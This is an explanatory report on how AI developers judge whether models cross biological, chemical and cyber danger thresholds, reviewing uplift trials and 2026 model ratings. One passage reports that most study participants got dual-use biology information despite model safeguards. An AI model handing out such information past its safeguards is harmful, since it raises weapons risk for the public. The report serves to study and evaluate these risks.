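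A made-up example shows how much uncertainty this rule can cover. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model is over the threshold, and the developer has a test with a cut-off score. A model over the threshold has a 70% chance of scoring above the cut-off, and a model under the threshold has a 20% chance of doing so by luck or because the test is too easy.

If the model scores above the cut-off, the chance that it is really over the threshold is (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 47%. If it scores below, the chance is (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8), or about 9%. A company that acted only when a crossing was more likely than not would do nothing in either case, while one that wanted the chance to be under 5% would add protections in both. So a developer that says it cannot rule out a dangerous ability may think the ability is quite unlikely or about as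 likely as not.

The rule has a drawback besides the inconvenience to users. Once models pass all the available tests, every new model gets the same verdict, whether it is slightly over the threshold or far beyond it.

The current edition of Anthropic's policy is less definite, because Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The burden of proof is still on the developer, but outsiders have less to check its argument against.

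OpenAI's written procedure starts with automated tests, for which the company sets score levels in advance. If a model stays below those levels, an internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it hasn't crossed the High threshold. If the model exceeds them, the group can find that it has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study, such as testing by experts or laboratory trials. The group weighs all the evidence, not only the scores. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities.

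Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, so that a model doesn't pass a critical level unnoticed between rounds of testing. After an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level. If the model is still far from it and the risk is acceptable, Google can update the alert threshold. This makes sense if the test was too easy, but it also lets Google respond to an alert by making later alerts less likely.

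Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each make the final decision internally. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the risk assessment. OpenAI's advisory group makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, and a board committee oversees the result. Google leaves the decision to the "appropriate governance function".

### Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's 2025 models

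Anthropic first used the rule to strengthen its protections in May 2025. When the edition of the policy described above took effect on May 14, all of the company's models were under its second level of safeguards, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). Later that month it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company was unable to rule out that the model could give novices the kind of help described in the threshold. Its evidence came from automated tests, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and trials that measured how much the model helped people with planning.

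Anthropic did not find that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. News reports that a company has "activated" protections are easy to misread as meaning that it found a dangerous ability, because a company takes the same action when it cannot rule one out.

OpenAI took a similar position. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI's executives expected some upcoming models to reach the High threshold in biology. In July, the company treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as High in biology and chemistry. It said this was a precaution, as it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did the same in August with the reasoning version of GPT-5.

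OpenAI's practice therefore came to resemble Anthropic's rule, although OpenAI's framework doesn't require the company to treat a threshold as crossed when it is unsure. In 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity.

### Where newer models stand

Anthropic has applied protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to later Claude models. It released Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 in early 2026. In May, it reported that its tests of Opus 4.8 were consistent with a model that can give specific, actionable information about known weapons and may save even experts substantial time. With the protections in place, it judged that the remaining risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.8 was very low but not negligible.

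Anthropic considers a result notable if a model scores above 0.80 on either of two long virology tasks, or at least matches the experts' average of 0.221 on a test of practical virology questions. Opus 4.8 scored 0.77 and 0.89 on the long tasks and 0.47 on the questions. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, scored slightly higher on the questions, at 0.50. Whether the protections apply doesn't depend on small differences between models.

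For novel weapons, the company judged that Opus 4.8 had not crossed the higher threshold. It relied largely on its earlier assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it had found limited in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and choosing between hypotheses. Those abilities are reasonable to look for when assessing whether a model can replace a leading scientist, but they are less relevant to whether it can speed up the work of a team's existing scientists.

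Anthropic made the same two judgments about Claude Mythos 5.1 later in 2026. It treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons, but concluded that the model can't replace the specialists needed for a novel one.

The public evidence supports the second conclusion, but the basis is narrow. The judgment depends mostly on a group of experts, possibly fewer than ten, who found the model's strategy, original ideas and technical guidance inadequate. Only three of them assessed chemical weapons. Anthropic let outside organizations examine a version of the model for other dangers, such as autonomous behavior, but has not disclosed any outside assessment of its chemical and biological abilities.

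One of the automated tests may also have understated what the model can do. In a biological design task, people could spend two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computer use and a million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). A million tokens costs $50 at the price of Fable 5.1, a related model, while two to three hours of work by a scientist paid $150 to $250 an hour would cost $300 to $750. A real weapons team would be unlikely to stop at $50, so a poor score on this budget is weak evidence about what the model could do with a larger one. This matters most when a company is trying to rule out a capability, because an underpowered test makes a model look safer than it is.

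### One set of scores under three frameworks

Suppose a company has just tested a new model, M. The model's scores and all the numbers in the last row are invented. The comparison levels in the first three rows are Anthropic's real ones, and for simplicity all three companies use them here.

| Test | Result for M | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | 0.78 | 0.80 is notable |
| Second long virology task | 0.84 | 0.80 is notable |
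| Practical virology questions | 0.35 | Experts average 0.22 |
| Written plans by novices, graded out of 100 | 48 on average with M | 30 without generative AI; 40 with the best models of 2023; 70 for a plan that graders think could work |

Anthropic would almost certainly treat M as over its threshold for known weapons. Although the low grades for the novices' plans suggest that M is below the threshold, M beat the comparison level on two tests and missed it on the other by only 0.02, so the results are not strong evidence that it lacks the necessary skills. Under the 2025 rule, that doubt would have been enough to treat M as over the threshold. The current policy has no fixed rule, but Anthropic applied the protections to Opus 4.8, which had a similar pattern of scores.

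Under OpenAI's framework, M could be rated either High or below High. The automated scores would probably lead the Safety Advisory Group to ask for deeper evidence, such as the planning exercise. M raises the average grade by about 18 points compared with the tools of 2021, which seems like meaningful assistance. But the help has to enable novices to create a threat, and the average plan would still fail. If one novice in 200 wrote a workable plan with M and nobody did without it, the rating would depend on how many novices a model has to enable. A literal reading of the text favors rating M below High, though OpenAI's conduct in 2025 suggests that it would apply the protections anyway.

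At Google, M would probably set off an alert. The company would then have to convert an 18-point gain into expected harm, and its framework has no formula for that. It might decide that M adds too little expected harm to reach the critical level but creates a material risk of a smaller attack, in which case M would reach the lower tier and Google would apply proportionate safeguards. It might equally decide that M reaches neither level.

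Changing the baseline would reduce the measured uplift from 18 points to 8, because novices with the best models of 2023 already score 40. That would matter a great deal to a company that had to prove M dangerous before acting, but less under Anthropic's approach, since a gain of 8 points doesn't show that M is safe.

The frameworks would mostly agree if the results were more extreme. If the novices had averaged 75 with M, all three companies would have strong grounds to treat M as over their main thresholds. If the novices had averaged 31, and M had scored 0.30 on both long tasks and well below the experts on the questions, none of the companies would have much reason to do so.

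## What uplift studies in biology and other weapons domains have found

Uplift studies have found that AI helps novices a great deal with difficult biology questions. The largest laboratory trial did not find that AI helped them finish a demanding sequence of practical work, but it used models from mid-2025, and too few people finished for the trial to rule out a substantial effect.

### How a study measures uplift

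Researchers usually assign people at random to a control group with ordinary tools, such as a search engine, or to a group that also has one or more AI models. Graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had AI. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot may already be more skilled or motivated than people who don't.

Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use safer substitutes, such as written plans or laboratory work with low-risk materials. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a condition in which the model does the task alone. If the model does as well alone as with a person, the person may only be passing on its answers.

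Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio:

U = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI)

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. The other common measure is the difference between the two results, in percentage points.

A ratio can mislead when the baseline is low, as these invented results show:

| | Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 people |
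|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard task | 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 points | 20 |
| Moderate task | 30% | 60% | 2 | 30 points | 300 |

The very hard task has the higher ratio, but AI enables 15 times as many additional people to complete the moderate task. Reporting only the ratio would rank the tasks in the wrong order for readers who want to know how many more people could do something dangerous.

If nobody in the control group succeeds but at least one person with AI does, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model may have given people an entirely new ability, which they think deserves the closest scrutiny. That makes sense in a large study, but in a small one the ratio can be infinite by chance. If a study has ten people per group, and everyone has a 10% chance of success with or without AI, a useless model would still produce an infinite ratio about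 23% of the time.

### Written plans

Early trials found little uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), lists several. In 2024 the research organization RAND compared attack plans from 15 teams and found no significant difference between plans made with and without AI. The same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild benefit.

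Anthropic's planning trial in May 2025 found a larger effect. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Gupta and colleagues give the ratios to the internet-only score as 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Each group had only 8 to 10 people. Every plan still contained critical failures. The scores are shares of the available points, not probabilities of success, and a plan with most of the points can still have no chance of working.

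The trial also shows why it is hard to choose a ratio that should trigger stronger safeguards. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing studies around the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold gain. No score in Anthropic's trial could have reached a fivefold trigger, because a perfect score is four times the control group's 25%. On a harder task where the control group scored 2%, a score of 10% would be enough. A trigger ratio therefore means little unless the company also states the baseline it expects.

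Anthropic ran a harder planning trial for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with PhD biologists who had no background in weapons or biodefense. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
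|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best one still had two critical failures. Since one critical failure is enough to make a protocol fail, a drop from 6.6 to 4.3 doesn't by itself make success more likely. It does suggest that the protocols need fewer corrections, which could matter if later models keep removing mistakes. Biologists with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than those with the older Opus 4.5, so the improvement hasn't been steady. The comparison isn't exact, because the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours and the others had three.

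Mythos Preview did about as well alone as it did with a biologist. A person who adds nothing to the model's plan might still be essential in a laboratory, but the trial didn't test laboratory work. Everyone who took part had a PhD, so the trial also can't show how much the model helps people with only basic training.

In September 2026, Anthropic ran a defensive exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to devise ways of protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher on average, but graders couldn't reliably tell them from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

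This suggests that the model can make up for much of a biologist's lack of specialist knowledge. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it, but the exercise didn't test that. It compared specialists with generalists, all of whom had AI, so it doesn't give an uplift figure.

### Difficult questions, with time to answer them

The strongest evidence that AI helps novices comes from work done entirely on a computer. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The researchers, mostly from SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI, gave them questions and problems from eight sets of biology tests. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later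 in the study, Claude Opus 4.

According to the abstract, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. That figure appears to be an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The two measures are close when accuracy is low but diverge as accuracy rises. Starting from 50% accuracy, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean about 81% accuracy, which is only 1.6 times as high.

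With AI, novices' average score on the practical virology test rose from 5% to 28%, compared with an expert average of 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison somewhat favors the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

AI didn't help on one long virology assignment, where the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. If they are right, much of the models' value on such tasks comes from helping people find the right document, and the models help less when someone already has it.

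Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, novices with AI averaged 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%. The novices may have ignored good advice or asked the wrong questions, so more practice with AI could increase the uplift. They were also often overconfident. When participants with AI said they were 100% confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, and in a laboratory such overconfidence could waste a week of work.

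Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. In their more detailed account, they say only that these participants gave no indication of difficulty, which is weaker evidence because some may have run into refusals without mentioning them. The participants were also answering test questions rather than asking for help building a weapon, so the figure doesn't show how often the safeguards would stop an attacker.

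### 153 beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this help carries over to practical work. From June to August 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site put 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off.

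The participants received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but no instruction in laboratory methods. They attempted five tasks, three of which together represented the work of producing a virus. The materials were low-risk, and the assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
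| Core task: growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Core task: assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Core task: producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Warm-up: measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Extra task: measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |

The AI group was slightly less likely to finish all three core tasks, which was the main measure. It did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the AI group's favor about 6% of the time.

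Among the 128 people who completed the study as planned, generally by attending at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells. That difference is significant, but excluding people who missed sessions loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because having AI may have affected who kept coming. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner.

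Hong and colleagues then divided the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group was ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent results would be, because someone who gives up at the first step of a task also misses all the later ones, so an early lead can carry over to later steps. In a statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

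### Why so few completions settle so little

Only nine people finished all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group's completion rate would have been higher, at 7.8% compared with 6.6% for the group without AI.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Only 6.6% of the internet group finished, so the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a completion rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (about 17%). The trial would therefore probably have missed a near-doubling of the completion rate.

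"No significant difference" therefore doesn't mean "no difference". Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers say in advance how large an effect would worry them and then check whether the data rule out an effect that large. The trial's 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting completions by three quarters or multiplying them by two and a half, but not with a fivefold increase.

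A rough calculation from the same counts gives a 95% interval for the difference between the groups, from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. Righetti's AI scenario, in which an extra 10% of people with science degrees could build a virus, is outside that range. The trial is therefore some evidence that mid-2025 models had not reached that level, but the evidence is limited because most of the participants hadn't finished a degree, and they had eight weeks to do simplified tasks.

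By combining results from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues get a more precise estimate: AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance, because they chose it after seeing how low the completion rates were. It also describes success on a single task, and someone trying to produce a virus has to succeed at every task.

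The trial still led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, according to reflections by one of its authors published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish, so they overestimated both the novices' ability and the benefit of AI. However, far more novices managed to grow cells than the researchers had expected, given that the task was thought to depend on tacit knowledge.

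### Wrong advice from the 2025 models

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 paper by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND, offered a further explanation for the low completion rate. The researchers went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA task, which begins with a choice of materials and method that people can make entirely on a computer.

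The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several options, only some of which were right. The notebooks show what they actually used in their last attempt:

- 60 people in the AI group asked for materials
- 33 of them used the right materials
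- 29 of those also used a suitable method
- 12 succeeded

The success rate in the practical part was therefore 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper limit, because some of those who chose wrongly might also have failed the practical part. The 29 who chose well may also have been more capable than average.

The models often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and handle badly written questions better. Future trials could therefore find more uplift, although beginners might still fail to follow better advice correctly in the lab.

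Bad advice also can't fully explain why so few people succeeded, because the internet group had no access to models and its success rate on the DNA task was about the same, at 18%. The mistakes do help explain why AI gave no advantage on a task where a good adviser should have been useful. SecureBio has argued elsewhere that people overestimate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. The reanalysis supports that view for this task, but practical failure could still matter a good deal, since at least 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach didn't succeed.

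### A pilot with ten people

The blog post *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) describes a much smaller trial run by Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day biology procedure. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

Three times as many people finished with AI as without it, but that was three people against one. If four of the ten participants would have finished with or without AI, dividing the ten at random would produce a split at least this favorable to AI about 26% of the time. The Los Alamos scientists say the trial was too small for firm statistical conclusions.

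The pilot was more informative about how AI can hinder people. In early tests with a version of ChatGPT that accepted visual and audio input, the model repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. An experienced technician would have ignored the advice, but a beginner might reasonably have kept looking for the button. A later setup with a different model reduced the problem.

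### All four kinds of weapon

Most uplift studies concern biology. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues reported on 527 participants with limited technical knowledge who wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. The study used a model that its developer hadn't yet released.

Each subject area had three groups of at most about 45 people. The control group planned with a search engine. A second group planned with the model from the start. The third planned without the model on one day and revised the plan with it on another. This design made it possible to measure the model's help with writing a plan separately from its help with improving one. Experts scored the plans without knowing whether AI had contributed.

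The paper counts uplift as "material" only if at least one score rises by 10% or more of its scale and the rise is statistically significant. These conditions must hold both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans.

| Subject | Material uplift, according to the paper | Model-assisted plans with expert-level instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% |
| Biological | No | 19% |
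| Radiological | Yes | 68% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% |

The radiological result is less certain than the table suggests. The paper's abstract calls the uplift "confirmed", and a summary elsewhere in the paper calls radiological risk "slightly above" the threshold, but the description of the results mentions significant radiological gains only for plans written from scratch. The recommendations call for an investigation of help with creating plans and don't mention revised ones. The result meets the paper's definition of material uplift only if revised radiological plans also improved enough. The safest reading is that the model helped novices write better radiological plans from scratch, and that the case for material uplift is incomplete.

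A separate test of reliability compares experts' estimates of how often the plans would succeed with how often real plots did. For radiological plots, the historical success rate was 3 in 42, or about 7%, and the experts gave the model-assisted plans an average of at least 21%. This doesn't resolve the question because the test has no control group. If experts are generally too optimistic about plans on paper, plans written without AI could pass it too.

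The paper's test of whether the model gives practical instructions is even weaker. A conversation passes if one of the model's answers contains a word such as "steps" and a scientific word such as "gram", so harmless text such as a bread recipe would probably pass too. More than 95% of the plans in every subject passed.

The negative results also have limits. The nuclear scenario covered obtaining and moving material, so it doesn't show whether the model could help design a weapon. In all four subjects, Gupta and colleagues corrected for making many comparisons, which reduces false positives but makes real effects easier to miss. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a danger is the worse error in this field, and that researchers should publish results both with and without such corrections.

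No one tried to carry out any of the plans, so the experts' scores are judgments about what might work. This limitation is especially important for radiological weapons, because a better plan doesn't supply the radioactive material. After the developer added protections and tested again with the same method, Gupta and colleagues report, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

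By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. That summer, people with access to o3 and similar models did no better than the internet group at finishing the core laboratory tasks. Chance in a small sample may explain some of the difference, but a gap between test scores and laboratory performance is to be expected for several reasons.

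Experts usually write the test questions. They know which details matter and use the right terms, so the questions already contain part of the expertise. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know what to describe. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never showed the models a picture of their work, although a picture can reveal a problem they wouldn't have thought to mention.

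Beginners are also worse at spotting mistakes. In tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Some of the errors were large, including amounts wrong by a factor of ten. The model readily corrected its plans when someone objected, but users had to notice the problem first.

Errors accumulate in a long project. A model that gives the right answer 90% of the time, independently for each question, has only about a 12% chance of getting 20 in a row right. A person can recover from many mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the difficulty, but recovery takes time and depends on noticing that something has gone wrong.

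Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some of the work is easier to learn by watching. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced of its value, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Newer tests are designed to reflect more of the messiness of real research. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting raw data. OpenAI argues that tests based on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday lab work, where experiments fail and observations conflict.

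Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records that a real laboratory had when it was deciding what to do next, and hid what it decided. The best of five agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Short hints improved matters enough to show that the agents often had the relevant knowledge and had failed to use it. (The criteria follow what the laboratory actually did, so an agent could lose marks for a different choice that would also have worked.)

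Reilly and colleagues tested the agents without human partners, so users' inexperience can't fully explain poor results on laboratory problems. Even late-2026 models are much better at answering well-defined questions than at deciding what to do next with incomplete evidence.

### What each kind of study can support

| Study | Can support | Can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Question-based test | That a model has, or lacks, particular knowledge | Whether a beginner could use that knowledge |
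| Planning trial | Whether people write better plans with AI | Whether anyone could carry the plans out |
| Laboratory trial | Whether people do better at specific practical tasks | Whether they could obtain materials, avoid detection and complete a whole attack |

Question-based tests were most useful when models did badly on them. A model that knew much less than an expert was unlikely to replace one, so a low score offered quick reassurance. Models now beat experts on many of these tests, and a high score rules out only one possible obstacle, lack of knowledge.

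Laboratory trials come closer to testing what the novice threshold describes, but they can overstate or understate what a novice could do with AI. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which made it easier than it would be for someone working alone. But they also banned study outside the sessions and gave participants only eight weeks. A patient attacker could spend longer, learn to use AI better and use tools that other people build around the models. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

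Vaccaro and colleagues propose using test scores to predict uplift between trials. Researchers would compare older models' scores with their measured uplift, then use that relationship to estimate a new model's uplift from its scores alone. So far there have been few trials, and they used different participants, tasks and baselines. The method also assumes that the relationship will hold for new models, but a new model might score only slightly higher on tests and still be much better at correcting a beginner's mistakes.

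Laboratory trials are rare more because of the time and staff they need than because of their cost. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one well-known set of biology questions. But it occupied four people full-time for more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. An author at METR suggests running trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for the models released in between.

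Under that schedule, each new model would be in use for some months before anyone tried it in a laboratory. The author considers this tolerable if misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the developer can still tighten its safeguards. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do that, because anyone may already have a copy.

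## Cyberattacks, where common misuse and catastrophic risk overlap

People commit computer crimes every day, with or without AI, and hacking is also one of the few ways a model might help cause a catastrophe. Ordinary cybercrime and catastrophic cyberattacks often require the same skills. Someone who breaks into a shop's network to steal card numbers may exploit the same software flaw as someone who breaks into a water company to cut off the supply. Biological attacks, by contrast, require knowledge, such as virology, that common misuse like writing scam emails does not.

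The damage from cyberattacks also ranges continuously, from one emptied bank account to a failing power grid. One of the most expensive attacks on record was NotPetya, a self-spreading program that disabled computers at companies around the world in 2017. The White House put the cost at about $10 billion, which is large enough to be a catastrophe under California's law, where the minimum loss is $1 billion, but far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition.

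Cyberattacks are frequent enough for developers to learn from them, which they can't do with pandemics. Software companies can also often send users a fix within days of learning about a flaw, while a vaccine takes months or years. Google expects automated defense and social adaptation to limit the damage if someone steals a model that is good at hacking, and considers defenses against some CBRN threats hard to build. Partly because states might want to steal models that are good at hacking, Google still recommends protecting them from theft as strongly as models that could help with CBRN attacks.

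But a fix protects only the people who install it, and some hospitals and factories run equipment that they can't easily update. A fix also can't undo the theft of records.

### The wording of the cyber thresholds

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw, and a hardened target is a system that its owner has taken care to protect. OpenAI uses all three terms in its two cyber levels. Google has one level, which is worded much more generally.

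| | What the model must be able to do | The danger | What the framework calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Many more attacks of existing kinds, which could upset the balance between attackers and defenders | Safeguards against misuse before release, and against the model's own misconduct before large-scale use inside the company |
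| OpenAI, Critical | Find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems and build exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | A single actor causing a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Not described further | Protection against theft, and a documented argument before release that the remaining risk is acceptable |

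OpenAI's High threshold in biology depends on whether a model helps novices. Neither of OpenAI's cyber levels specifies who is using the model, so a tool that let 100 professional hackers do the work of 10,000 could reach High without helping any beginners. Google's cyber level specifies neither the attacker's skill nor the strength of the target's defenses.

### What they add to a ban on hacking

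Usage policies forbid breaking into other people's computers. Asking a model to help break into a former partner's email violates these policies, but a model that could do it might be far below OpenAI's High capability threshold. OpenAI's levels depend on how much of an attacker's work the model can take over, how many attacks that makes possible, and how well protected the victims can be.

Automation matters because skilled labor has always limited hacking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hackers carry out 50,000 serious break-ins a year and each costs the victim $200,000, for a total of $10 billion. If automation allowed 20 times as many break-ins at the same average cost, the total would be $200 billion. That would reach the scale in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, even though no individual attack was worse than before. (The average loss would probably fall, because attackers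 would move on to poorer victims and defenders would respond.)

At the High level, the catastrophe may therefore consist of many ordinary crimes. Meta's framework goes further, with a threshold for widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Most companies address scams through their usage policies instead. Meta's wording appears in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026), which compares members' thresholds as of January 2026.

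### Why developers find the line hard to draw

The Forum recommends starting a threat model with the worst plausible outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. The developer then describes an attacker, a target and each stage of the attack, and identifies the stages where most attackers fail today. A model that helps people complete one of those stages adds more risk than a model that speeds up a stage they already find easy.

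Most members' thresholds are based on versions of two abilities: helping people with little security training carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out a complete attack without human intervention. Amazon's threshold is unusual in referring to a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking.

As in biology, companies haven't agreed on how much help is "significant". In cyber, they also haven't agreed on what counts as "state of the art" security, and that standard changes as defenders improve. A system that was well protected in 2024 may be an easy target in 2026, so the same threshold wording can come to describe a different level of ability.

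The frameworks also generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded attackers, although the Forum acknowledges that they may be able to do the most harm. The Forum does not settle how to compare help that makes thousands of beginners slightly more dangerous with help that makes one huge attack possible.

Testing doesn't settle these questions. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, so the task itself reveals that there is something to find. Cyber ranges simulate whole networks, but usually without anyone defending them. Models' training data may also have included the answers to public tests. The Forum advises developers to weigh several kinds of evidence together, but says it is still unclear which combination is enough.

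### From High to Critical in 2026

OpenAI's models improved quickly at these exercises. GPT-5 scored 27% on one capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In December OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High, and it later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating.

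On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. As with the biology ratings, this was not a finding that Astra had these abilities. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

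By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws that had become public only that summer. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. In expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

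This is good evidence that Astra can find and exploit zero-days in well-protected software, though a browser and an operating system are only two of the "many" critical systems in the definition. A model can also qualify by planning and carrying out a complete attack on a defended organization, but the September 1 announcement describes no test in which Astra did this.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. In its system card, OpenAI (2026) calls Astra its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity and the most capable model it has broadly deployed. At launch, the public version could help with defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws, but OpenAI had blocked advanced uses such as creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers had access to the advanced abilities, and OpenAI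 planned to extend that access to trusted defenders through a program called Daybreak.

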